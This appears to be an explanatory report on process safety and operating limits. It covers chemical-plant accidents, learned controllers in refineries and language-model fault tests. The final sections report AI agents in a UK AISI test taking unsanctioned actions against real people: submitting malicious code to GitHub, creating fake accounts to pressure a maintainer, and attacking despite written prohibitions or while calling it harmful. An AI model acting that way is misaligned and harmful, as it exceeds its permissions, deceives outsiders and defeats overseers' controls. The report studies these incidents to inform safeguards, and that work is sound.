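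Elliott et al. (2007) compared the injury rates of US chemical plants with their major accidents from 1996 to 2000. They caution that a management system may affect everyday injuries and catastrophes differently. There seems to be no controlled study of how alarm rationalisation or change reviews affect accident rates. Companies that improve their alarm systems usually report fewer alarms rather than fewer accidents.

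It is hard to tell whether these practices reduce accidents, in large part because accidents are rare. Suppose an alarm programme prevents 30 percent of accidents. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this, with a 5 percent risk of a false positive, researchers would need to see about 150 accidents in the plants without the programme. At 10 accidents per thousand sites a year, roughly the EPA's figure, they would have to follow 1,500 sites with the programme and 1,500 without it for ten years.

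Tier 1 releases are much more common, at 0.84 per refinery in 2025. For a study that counted these, 35 refineries in each group would be enough after about five years, if the refineries were otherwise alike. API's members therefore already collect enough release data for such a study, but they would also have to record when each refinery adopted each practice and publish the figures for each refinery. The result would apply mainly to ordinary releases, and a practice that prevents those might do less to prevent rare disasters.

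### The bias in accident reports

The CSB investigates plants that have had accidents, so its reports can't show how common a fault is elsewhere. If 80 of 100 plants with accidents had badly managed alarms, but so did 80 of every 100 plants without accidents, the fault wouldn't distinguish the two groups. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes the warning that mattered much easier for them to pick out than it was for the crew.

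Accidents that operators prevent mostly go unrecorded. In 2019, operators at Toledo stopped an overflow in time, but it appears in a public report only because a worse one followed. A crew that shuts a plant down early may never learn whether it prevented an explosion or only lost a day's production.

Accident reports are still good evidence where the mechanism is simple. If a valve closes when a vessel is nearly full, no more liquid can come in through it, and engineers can test the valve hundreds of times. They don't need national statistics to show that this would have helped at Toledo. The value of a change review, by contrast, depends on whether the reviewers ask the right question, and at Torrance five people approved a document without asking it. The case for engineered controls is therefore much stronger than the case for reviews, training or stop-work authority.

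### Are some accidents unavoidable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned or can easily see. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another quickly, with little slack for recovery. Perrow placed chemical plants in this group, along with nuclear power stations.

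Perrow's main case was the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, but a control-room lamp showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. Other readings suggested that the reactor held too much water, so operators cut back the emergency cooling and part of the core melted. Perrow also pointed out that safeguards add parts, which can fail in new ways. In 1966, a metal plate added late as a safety measure came loose inside the Fermi reactor near Detroit and blocked the coolant.

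He thought management could not solve this, because tight coupling requires central control and drilled procedures, which conflict with the freedom to improvise that people on the spot need to handle complexity.

A group at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, found organisations that seemed to combine central control with local decision-making. US aircraft carriers kept a strict hierarchy in quiet periods. When flying was busy, decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank, and even junior sailors could halt a landing. Crews trained constantly and checked one another's work. The group also studied air traffic control and a nuclear power station, and called all of these high-reliability organisations. Their best evidence is that such organisations complete a very large number of dangerous operations with few serious accidents.

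This research has the opposite weakness to the CSB's because it studies organisations that succeeded. Without comparing them with similar organisations that failed, it can't show that these habits made the difference. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the safety record of US nuclear weapons and found more close calls than the Berkeley group's ideas would suggest. In 1968, for instance, a bomber carrying nuclear weapons crashed in Greenland near the warning radar it was there to watch as a backup.

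Nancy Leveson and three colleagues criticised both schools in 2009. They thought Perrow too pessimistic, because designers can often make a system simpler or give it more slack. Air traffic controllers create slack by keeping aircraft well apart, so their work is a poor example of the tightly coupled systems Perrow had in mind. Leveson and her colleagues also objected that reliability is not the same as safety. The Mars Polar Lander's parts worked as specified, for example, but it probably crashed in 1999 because its software registered the jolt of its legs unfolding as a landing and shut off the engines too early.

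Leveson treats safety as a control problem. People and machines have to keep a system within certain constraints, which requires feedback and an adequate model of what they control. Managers and regulators need the same to control the organisation below them. One of her best examples is the US Navy's submarine safety programme. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. It then introduced strict certification, with documentary proof for every critical part, and has lost no certified submarine since. Submarines changed in other ways too, and there is no comparison group, but the difference is so large that the programme very likely contributed to it.

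Perrow claimed that accidents would keep happening, which can be true even if they become rarer, so falling accident rates can't settle this dispute. The Toledo fire supports him up to a point, since a unit that everyone thought was bypassed sent liquid into the fuel system. But a single automatic valve would have stopped the liquid, which fits Leveson's view better, as do most of the accidents described so far.

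### Texas City and Toledo

The 2005 explosion at Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. Little about it was mysterious. The overfilled tower spilled through its relief valves into a drum that vented to the open air, and the liquid overflowed that too and formed a vapour cloud. Seventeen years later a tower at BP's Toledo refinery overflowed into another drum. The CSB compared the two:

| | Texas City, 2005 | Toledo, 2022 |
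|---|---|---|
| Tower outlet while filling | Closed | Closed by the previous shift |
| Tower's high-level alarm | On throughout the startup | Shelved |
| Display comparing flows in and out | None | None |
| Automatic protection against overfilling the tower | None | Considered, not installed |
| Approved procedure for what the crew did | None | None |
| Shift handover | Poorly documented | Board operator's log missing |

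The CSB looked for matches to the Texas City findings, which favours similarities. The accidents also differed. For example, the level instruments on the Toledo tower suited the liquid inside, unlike those at Texas City. But Toledo's lack of the display and automatic protection is hard to excuse, because the CSB had recommended both after Texas City.

It had addressed that recommendation to the Texas City refinery. BP eventually closed every recommendation from the investigation, so its records could show the work as complete while Toledo lacked the same protection. BP also had a reminder in December 2005, when a tower at its refinery in Whiting, Indiana, overfilled during a startup with its outlet closed. Liquid reached the fuel gas system, and flames shot out of two furnaces. In 2007 an independent panel called Toledo's safety culture weak. BP told the CSB that it knew of no later assessment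 of process safety culture there.

ExxonMobil responded to Texas City by checking about 500 of its own pressure vessels for the risk of overfilling, and found that 30 percent needed further protection. This is rare evidence from plants that had not had such an accident, and it suggests that inadequate protection against overfilling was common. The wider industry did less. API revised its guidance on relief systems to cover overfilled vessels, but in 2024 it still had no guidance on how to prevent refinery towers and drums from overfilling.

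## How do plants use controllers learned from data?

Some plants now let a neural network or similar program, trained on data, adjust a unit's valves and setpoints. Engineers can watch what such a controller does but often can't explain why, so they apply the limits, alarms and shutdown systems they already use for poorly understood processes. The published results are mostly good, but nearly all come from companies that sell or use these controllers.

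### Training on a simulator or on plant records

Most of these controllers come from reinforcement learning, in which a program makes adjustments, receives a score for the results, and gradually changes its behaviour to score higher. For a distillation column, the score might rise when the liquid level stays near its target and fall with each tonne of steam used. Training produces a policy, a rule that turns the latest measurements into the next adjustment. Training improves only what the score measures, so engineers have to include everything that matters in the score.

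The program practises on a simulator because a real plant can't provide enough trials. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) notes that chemical plants must strictly meet quality and safety requirements, and that detailed simulators can be too slow to generate the training data. Engineers can build the simulator from the plant's design, or fit a neural network to years of operating records. The US company Imubit does the latter, as Buenemann explains in *Answers to common questions about closed-loop AI control*.

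Dynamic matrix control (DMC) also relies on plant data, but engineers can look up in its table of step responses how a temperature should react to more air. A neural network can represent nonlinear responses that the table can't. Imubit's training also works out the policy in advance, whereas DMC has to calculate its moves while the plant runs. But engineers can't look up a response in the network, so they have to try inputs and see what comes out.

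Operating records also contain a trap that step tests avoid. Suppose that a disturbance *d* heats a reactor and each unit of extra cooling, *u*, lowers its temperature by two degrees:

*temperature change = d − 2u*

If operators always add 0.4 units of cooling for each degree of disturbance, then *u* = 0.4*d* and the temperature still rises by 0.2*d*. In the records, the temperature is then half a degree higher for each extra unit of cooling. A model fitted only to cooling and temperature would have the wrong sign for the effect of cooling, and a feedback controller with the wrong sign makes the error grow.

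Records are more useful if operators sometimes changed the cooling for other reasons. In *Plantwide AI optimisation and beyond*, Legrande and McCloud (2025) recommend many years of history with plenty of setpoint changes. Legrande works for Big West Oil, a refiner in Utah, and McCloud for Imubit. Big West first had to change how it stored data, because compression had removed detail that the model needed. Imubit also has engineers add what the records lack, such as mass balances and corrected gains.

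### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

The most fully described case is a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, at a synthetic rubber plant that JSR owned until 2022 and ENEOS Materials owns now. The column separates butadiene, an ingredient of rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. It runs on steam and on waste heat from elsewhere in the plant. Operators had to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, and rain or a change in air temperature could upset the balance.

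Engineers had tried to automate this with conventional loops and predictive control but failed. Operators therefore adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by the control-system maker Yokogawa. In August 2020, Yokogawa and JSR began a project to hand the valves to a learned controller, with a subsidy from Japan's industry ministry. They moved towards direct control in stages:

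1. The learning program practised on a simulator of the plant. About 30 trials were enough, according to Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023), written by a Yokogawa vice president.
2. Engineers checked the controller against past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong, and then against live data. They also asked whether experienced operators were satisfied with its instructions.
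3. For six months, operators reviewed its recommended valve settings and typed in those they accepted.
4. The controller then moved the valves itself, within rule-based limits. The existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch it off.

Yokogawa (2022) announced that the controller had run the column for 35 days in a row, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, and had made only saleable product. The companies had set a target of 30 days. Nobody took over manually, but in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the production team recalls several phone calls from operators asking if they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

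The trial then continued for about a year, with air temperatures varying by about 40 °C, before the plant formally adopted the controller. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the controller had cut steam use by 40 percent compared with manual control. This is the companies' own figure. The baseline is the steam used when operators held the liquid level by making an adjustment every 15 minutes, so the figure does not show an improvement over a working automatic controller.

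The companies' accounts differ on how well the controller worked after changes to the plant. The 2023 announcement says the same model could stay in use after modifications during a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa's later account says a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after the shutdown that followed the trial. The two accounts may refer to different shutdowns, but they leave unclear how long any one version ran unchanged.

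In 2026 an ENEOS Materials manager, Yoshiro Sakura, told Yokogawa's user conference that the controller had been in routine use for more than four years without model-related problems. That is good evidence about everyday running but weaker evidence about rare faults, because a controller that had a fault every 16 months on average would still have about a 5 percent chance of running for four years without one.

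### Later use in refineries and gas plants

In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced that several learned controllers were working together at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia to run the unit that removes acidic gases from natural gas with amine solution. Engineers trained the controllers on a simulator, then introduced them in three phases. In early results, the unit used 10 to 15 percent less amine and steam and about 5 percent less power, according to Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025). A detailed evaluation was still under way.

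According to Imubit's *Customers and results*, more than 100 of the company's controllers are in use worldwide. One runs on a fluid catalytic cracker (FCC) at the oil company MOL Group, which presented the case in October 2026. In *Closed-loop control on a refinery debutanizer, FCC riser and diesel stripper*, Buenemann reports that operators at an unnamed US refinery changed the FCC's riser temperature only about once a week until a learned controller took over the setpoint.

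Big West began with the debutaniser, an undersized tower that separates the lighter products of its FCC. The tower often flooded with liquid, so operators ran it cautiously, which limited the whole FCC. A learned controller now adjusts two settings together, and throughput has risen by 2 percent, according to Legrande and McCloud's article in the refining magazine PTQ (2025).

The refinery also let a learned controller run closer to a limit. The refinery had kept its diesel's flash point, the temperature at which the vapour can ignite, 5 to 10 °F above the specification because of flooding and uncertain measurements. Steadier control let it cut this margin by 4 to 5 °F. But the controller relies on a flash point that software estimates from other measurements, and with a smaller margin, an error in that estimate is more likely to put the diesel out of specification. The same trade-off would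 be much more serious if the limit protected people or equipment.

### Keeping a learned controller within bounds

In most refinery installations, the learned controller changes setpoints and leaves the valves to conventional control. Imubit's descriptions, including Imubit's *Operate and monitor AI in production*, give roughly this sequence:

1. Engineers set a permitted range for each setpoint. Operators can tighten it, and can also limit how far the setpoint may move at each step.
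2. At intervals of between a minute and an hour, the learned controller reads the measurements and sends new setpoints within those limits.
3. The conventional loops, or a predictive controller above them, move the valves to reach the setpoints.
4. Alarms, interlocks and the safety instrumented system go on working separately.
5. If an instrument fails unexpectedly, the learned controller switches itself off and the conventional control continues. Operators can also take over at any time.

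Suppose the riser temperature setpoint is 1,000 °F, must stay between 985 and 1,010 °F, and can move by at most 1 °F every ten minutes. If a faulty policy outputs a setpoint of 1,030 °F, the actual setpoint takes 100 minutes to reach 1,010 °F and then stops. This gives the board operator time to notice, and the setpoint never leaves the range that engineers have already judged acceptable.

These bounds work less well when each setpoint is within its range but the combination is unsafe, just as either valve at Monaca was safe to open only if the other stayed shut. A setpoint that is normally safe can also become dangerous after equipment fails. Engineers can write limits for the combinations they know about, but a partial model won't include all the dangerous ones.

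Switching off isn't always safe either. PERA's *Lessons Learned for AI in Plants*, by the control engineer Gary Rathwell, describes a high-pressure polyethylene reactor that operators could not control by hand if its digital controller failed. An emergency shutdown would probably have destroyed the compressor house and killed everyone inside. Engineers therefore wrote automatic sequences that recognised the plant's state and ramped it down, held it steady or resumed circulation.

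Plants also need a rule for returning to automatic control. The US National Society of Professional Engineers describes an incident at an Australian coal mine in 2023, when self-driving trucks lost contact with their control system. An excavator operator climbed out of his cab during the outage. The connection came back as he was returning, and a truck started moving, reversed and hit the excavator. Nobody was hurt. A plant can avoid a similar accident by requiring an operator to check the process and then switch the learned controller back on by hand.

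At Yokkaichi, the learned controller moves the valves directly, and no conventional loop beneath it can do the same job. If the controller stops, a person has to go back to adjusting two valves every 15 minutes.

### Language models on a simulated plant

Researchers have also tested whether language models can help when a plant develops a fault. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the language model suggest a recovery action and a separate program check it before the plant carries it out.

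Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, compared several such checks on a simulated plant that makes acetone in a reactor and purifies it in a distillation column. The plant has eight control loops, 22 alarms and 11 interlocks. The language models could change setpoints and throughput, start spare pumps and request a few other operations, but could not alter or bypass the interlocks. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination of model and check once through 20 fault scenarios. Without a language model, 18 of the 20 ended in a plant stop. With one, the number of stops was:

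| Model | No check | Second language model | Simulation | Written rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, deciding repeatedly | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, deciding after new events | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B, after new events | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B, after new events | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, after new events | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

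The checks made a large difference for the smallest model, and for GPT-5 nano when it could intervene every five minutes. The written rules required each action to have supporting evidence, the right authority and the correct procedure. They may have helped the smallest model partly because filling in a structured record guided it towards a usable command.

The least reliable check was review by another copy of the language model that had proposed the action. Both copies could make the same mistake, so they were not independent layers, just as an alarm and a trip that share a sensor are not independent.

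One scenario shows why limiting commands to a permitted range isn't enough. GPT-5 nano, with no check on its actions, lowered the liquid-level setpoint of a leaking drum. The command was within the permitted range, but it drained the drum faster, and the plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with 36 minutes when nobody intervened. When a simulation checked the proposals, the system instead reduced throughput and the demand for liquid from the drum, which kept enough liquid in it until the leak ended.

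The fall from 18 stops to between five and eight looks better than it is, because in the comparison runs nobody responded to the faults at all. A human operator would also have started the spare pump after a pump failure, and many plants have logic that does so automatically. The simulated clock stopped while the models were deciding, and the slowest combination took almost seven minutes per decision on average, about as long as the fastest fault took to stop the plant. The simulations used as a check were exact copies of the plant, so they left out the problem of a partial model.

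However, the four language models were small and much weaker than the best available in late 2026. Stronger models might diagnose faults better, but that wouldn't be enough in every scenario. In four scenarios the condenser lost cooling, and Vyas and Mercangöz found no single permitted action that kept the plant within its limits. An early, orderly shutdown may be the right response in those cases.

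There seems to be little published evidence on how well language-model assistants advise board operators in working control rooms. Frank (2024), in *AI and Process Safety*, reported errors and gaps when he asked AI systems about process safety, and advised caution, especially for less experienced staff. The models have improved greatly since then, but his concern about inexperienced staff still applies, because they are the most likely to need the advice and the least likely to notice when it is wrong.

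### AI in safety functions

The learned controllers described so far run the process, and a separate system shuts it down. Safety standards offer little support for putting AI in the shutdown system. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard behind IEC 61511, advises against using AI to correct faults in safety software at safety integrity level (SIL) 2 and above. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, discusses ways of using AI in and around safety functions but sets no requirements.

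It is hard to show that a learned shutdown function is reliable enough. Repeated tests work for an ordinary trip because its valve has to do the same thing every time. A neural network's output depends on the whole combination of readings, so the network could pass 300 tests and still fail in a real emergency with a combination the tests did not include.

Japan has published detailed guidance on AI elsewhere in a plant. Fire and Disaster Management Agency's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability* connects the evaluation of an AI system to the plant's existing hazard studies. Developers turn each safety aim into something they can measure, as in this case from Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes' *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), in which ENEOS Corporation and the AI company Preferred Networks planned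 to automate plant operation:

| Aim | Measurable requirement |
|---|---|
| Never run the equipment beyond its design limits | The AI's outputs stay within a safe range |
| Recognise conditions outside the training data | The AI seldom treats unfamiliar conditions as familiar |
| Reduce the operator's work | Weather and other disturbances set off almost no alarms |

The second requirement is the hardest to test, because developers have to find examples of conditions they did not expect. The interlocks and safety valves stay separate from the AI in this case too.

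### Lost skills and untested conditions

A learned controller is most likely to stop, or to need stopping, in unusual conditions, when manual control is hardest. Operators who joined the Yokkaichi plant after 2022 may have had little practice operating those two valves by hand. Staff there also see a benefit, because watching the controller has taught them new ways to run the column.

Big West uses its learned models to train operators. New operators used to learn by shadowing a colleague, which limited them to what that colleague knew. According to Legrande (2025), they now practise handling upsets, such as lost cooling or a sudden change in feed, on an offline copy of the controller and its simulator, and compete for the best economic result. This is probably better than shadowing alone, but the simulator was trained on the same records as the controller, so it is least realistic in the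 conditions where the controller is most likely to fail. Running the plant manually for regular shifts in calm conditions would give operators practice on the real process.

Plant records also contain few examples of serious upsets and no data on newly installed equipment. Buenemann says that after a major change to a unit, the slowest part of retraining is collecting enough data from the new conditions. The controller therefore has the least relevant data just after a restart, when accidents are also more likely. Cautious operators would leave it off, or use it only for advice, until engineers had compared its predictions with the changed unit's behavior.

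Rohe, writing for the supplier Imubit in *Closed-loop AI and process control*, agrees that poor data and models that become outdated are real problems. Imubit monitors its controllers and proposes retraining when a plant's operation shifts.

Rathwell is less worried and considers new regulation of AI in plants unnecessary. He argues that for about 50 years plants have safely used controllers their staff did not understand. In the 1990s, for example, operators of a urea reactor often couldn't explain the actions of a rule-based program. They relied on alarms, written responses and a lead operator who supervised the program as he would a person. Rathwell's examples support using ordinary safeguards with a learned controller. But he chose them from projects he had led, and in all of them the safeguards worked. At Toledo, by contrast, the alarms overwhelmed the operators, who had no written response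 for the drum that overflowed.

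## Can operating limits be set for an AI model whose internals are partly understood?

Companies can set operating limits for an AI model without understanding its internals, as long as software outside the model does the measuring and enforcing. Limits on what happens inside the model, which would be more like a limit on tube temperature, are still experimental. Testing doesn't make up for the lack of established internal limits, because a model that passes a long run of tests may still fail many times when people use it millions of times a day.

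### What there is to measure

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. The easiest things to limit are its conditions of use:

| Limit on | What the software checks | Response at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and permissions | A list of actions open to the agent's account | The request fails |
| Spending | A running total | Payments stop |
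| Task length | Steps taken or hours elapsed | The task pauses until a person approves more |
| Users | Identity, age or professional licence | The software refuses access |
| Subject | A judgement about what the text concerns | The software blocks the reply or passes it to a person |

Most of these limits are counts or lists, so the software can apply them whatever led the agent to make the request. Limits on subject matter are harder to apply because deciding whether a conversation concerns chemical weapons, for example, usually takes a second learned model, whose mistakes are also hard to predict.

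Plant engineers derive many limits from known kinds of damage. Nobody has a comparable list for AI models, but an operator can work backwards from the loss it is willing to accept. Suppose that a company runs 200 copies of an agent and could bear a loss of $10,000 a day. It should cap each copy at

*$10,000 / 200 = $50 a day*

Setting a higher cap would mean assuming that only a few copies go wrong at once. That is a bad assumption when all 200 are the same model, because one misleading instruction could affect them all.

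Some permissions are dangerous only in combination. An agent that can read private files, read web pages written by strangers and send messages could leak the files if one of those pages contains hidden instructions (prompt injection). Withdrawing any one of the three permissions during the task prevents that leak, much as an interlock at Monaca could have kept two valves from being open at the same time.

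AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also publish safety frameworks with capability thresholds, which serve a different purpose from operating limits. A typical threshold is the point at which a model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon. Once tests suggest that a model has reached it, the company is supposed to apply stronger safeguards. The plant equivalent is OSHA's threshold of 10,000 pounds of flammable gas, which determines whether the safety rule covers a process but not when a board operator should shut it down.

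### An operating envelope for acne

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. The patient supplies photographs and a medical history, and the app calculates a severity score, according to Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*. The stages of review come from Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, an article in Becker's Hospital Review. Together the rules form an envelope much like a plant's:

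| Part of the envelope | Rule in the pilot |
|---|---|
| Permitted cases | Mild to moderate acne |
| Permitted actions | Prescribing from a short list of treatments applied to the skin |
| Response outside the envelope | Referral to a doctor |
| Supervision of the first 100 patients | A doctor approves every prescription |
| Supervision up to the 500th | The AI prescribes and a doctor reviews each case afterwards |
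| Supervision after that | A doctor checks a weekly sample |

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with the company lasts 12 months from the launch and covers only the activities in the proposal that the state approved. Any amendment needs the signature of every party, so the company can't add drugs to the list on its own. It also can't use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical harm.

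The short list is the strongest of these limits. Software can reject any prescription for a drug that isn't on it, so even an AI that badly misreads a case can prescribe only the wrong skin treatment. That could irritate the skin or be unsuitable in pregnancy, but it is far less dangerous than the wrong heart drug.

The limit on severity is weaker. If the AI's own score determines which patients see a doctor, scoring a severe case as mild leads to the wrong treatment and also prevents the referral. A plant has the same weakness when an alarm and a trip share a sensor.

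The first stages also provide limited evidence. A run of 100 prescriptions without an error shows only that the error rate is below about 3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. A run of 500 shows that it is below about 0.6 percent. Checking a weekly sample is a slow way to find rare errors. If 1 percent of prescriptions are wrong and the doctor checks 20 a week, the chance of seeing an error in any given week is 18 percent.

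Another Utah pilot, run by a company called Legion, sets a target agreement rate for each stage as well as a number of requests. The Utah Department of Commerce requires a doctor to review the first 250 requests before any prescription goes to the pharmacy, and to agree with the AI in more than 98 percent of them. The next 1,000 are reviewed after the prescription is sent, with a target above 99 percent, followed by monthly random samples. The targets allow at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. With that many disagreements, the true rate could be about 3.6 percent in the first stage and 1.6 percent in the second. Agreement is also an imperfect measure, because the doctor and the AI can make the same mistake.

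Legion's system must hand the patient to a human clinician at once if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, pregnancy or severe side effects, or if the patient asks. These are critical limits with a predetermined action, like those in a refinery. But all of them except the patient's request depend on the AI recognising a medical problem.

### A test with two limits removed

A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, shows what can happen outside a model's usual operating limits. In July 2026, AISI challenged AI agents to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, staff had allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block help with cyberattacks. They wanted to measure the most the models could do, and evaluators commonly tested models this way.

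The exercise consisted of 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 did this in nine of its 43 runs, as the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. The tenth run involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack. It submitted malicious code to a real GitHub project, trying to get it into software that other people use, and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The actions began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic and stopped the tests within an hour.

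Staff at Torrance had also put equipment into an unusual mode for a good reason, without limits set for that mode. AISI's agents needed the internet to download tools. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not reassess it quickly enough as models became more capable. A limit on conditions of use therefore applies to a particular model in a particular mode, and operators need to check it again when either changes. AISI could have let the agents download tools from named sites while blocking uploads and new accounts, though the test would have been less realistic. It already used finely tuned network controls in all its other evaluations, and now requires staff to justify internet access each time.

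In some runs, a faulty prompt also contributed by leading the agent to believe, wrongly, that no permitted solution existed. But agents behaved the same way in some runs with correct instructions.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests by one outside partner. AISI had intended to connect its agents to the internet, whereas a misconfiguration had connected these agents. The instructions stated that the agent was in a simulation with no internet access, but nobody had enforced that limit.

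### Whether a written rule is enough

AISI had not specifically told its agents to avoid attacking through the open internet or deceiving people. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the incident in a simulation to see whether more information or a direct instruction would have helped.

Long tasks produce more text than a model can work with at once, so software periodically replaces the record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. When they resumed the task, Mythos 5 went on with the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions.

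When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be from about 3 to 31 percent. The rule might have more effect in the main instructions, where an operator would normally put it, and other parts of the summary contradicted it. Still, a written prohibition is an administrative control, and here it made attacks much rarer but didn't eliminate them. AISI (2026) likewise concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

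Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 new simulated challenges, each of which began with a summary of failed attempts. They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the test, and looked in its written reasoning for why it otherwise stopped:

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
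| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The two zeros at the bottom may have different causes. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it met or expected obstacles, so its rate might rise if an attack were easier. In one Mythos 5 run, the obstacles were a blocked email port and a test that GitHub uses to keep out automated accounts. Neither obstacle depends on knowing how the model works, which is good evidence for limits of this kind. But a more capable model may get past an obstacle that stopped an earlier one.

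### Does a model have dominant variables?

Operators can run a fluid catalytic cracker (FCC) with a partial model because two temperatures determine most of its important behaviour. It would be much easier to set operating limits for an AI model if a few measurable quantities determined most of its important behaviour too.

One candidate is what the model says when asked whether an action is acceptable. In the reconstructed incident, Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 such questions separately. After about four additions to the summary, it answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but the rate of attacks didn't change. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in conditions where their answers described the attack as harmful. Like the level transmitter's reading at Texas City, these answers can look right while the quantity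 that matters is far out of range.

The model's written reasoning is a better source but also incomplete. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people. Sometimes the reasoning was conveniently wrong. For example, Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for AI coding tools as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep one.

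Interpretability research looks at the numbers inside the network instead. While a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations, written *a*. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, prompted models both to show a trait, such as flattery, and to avoid it. The difference between the average activations in the two cases gives a direction, *v*, and the reading for the trait is

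*s = a · v*

which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. With *v* = (0.6, 0.8) and *a* = (1, 2), the reading is 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2. Real activations have thousands of numbers. Readings taken before a reply began helped to predict how strongly the reply would show the trait, and adding *v* to the activations made the trait stronger. But the readings mostly distinguished broadly different instructions and were less good at picking up subtle differences.

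Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) turned such a reading into a limit in *The Assistant Axis*. They found a direction that separates a model's usual role as an assistant from other characters it can play. If the reading falls below a floor, *f*, they correct the activations by

*new a = a + (f − s) × v*

With a floor of 3, the example becomes (1.48, 2.64), which has a reading of exactly 3. Such a floor is an operating limit on an internal state, with an automatic action attached. It roughly halved harmful replies to prompts that use a character to get round a model's safeguards, with little loss of ability. However, about half the harmful replies remained, which is far short of partial control, and the tests used open models much weaker than the best now available.

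*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) provides further evidence that broad internal variables exist. Models trained to give bad advice in a narrow field also behaved badly in unrelated ones, and one internal feature, named the "toxic persona", influenced this change most.

Improvements in behaviour don't seem to spread as easily. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, a co-author of the first two papers, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape the character of Claude, Anthropic's model, often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect the same of Mythos 5. They think its training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks,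 but they lacked the information about that training to check.

No known reading of a model's internals serves nearly the role that temperature does in a fluid catalytic cracker (FCC). For now, such readings are most useful for setting informational limits.

### What testing can show

If a model fails in a share *p* of uses, the chance that *n* independent tests all succeed is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that the tests leave plausible, which is about *3/n*. For a model with a million uses a day:

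| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true number may be far lower, but 10,000 tests can't rule out 300 failures a day. A company that can't tolerate that many would do better to add a safeguard that works independently of the model. A permission check that stops 99 of every 100 harmful actions, for example, would cut 300 failures a day to three.

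The bound also assumes that the tests are independent. Running 100 variations of each of 100 scenarios gives 10,000 tests, but they may provide little more information about new scenarios than 100 tests would. In AISI's July exercise, even separate runs were not independent, because one agent left messages and accounts on GitHub that later agents found and used. Opus 5.5 did not try to deliver malicious code in any of the 100 later scenarios. If these were a random sample of such challenges, it could still try in up to about 3 percent of new ones.

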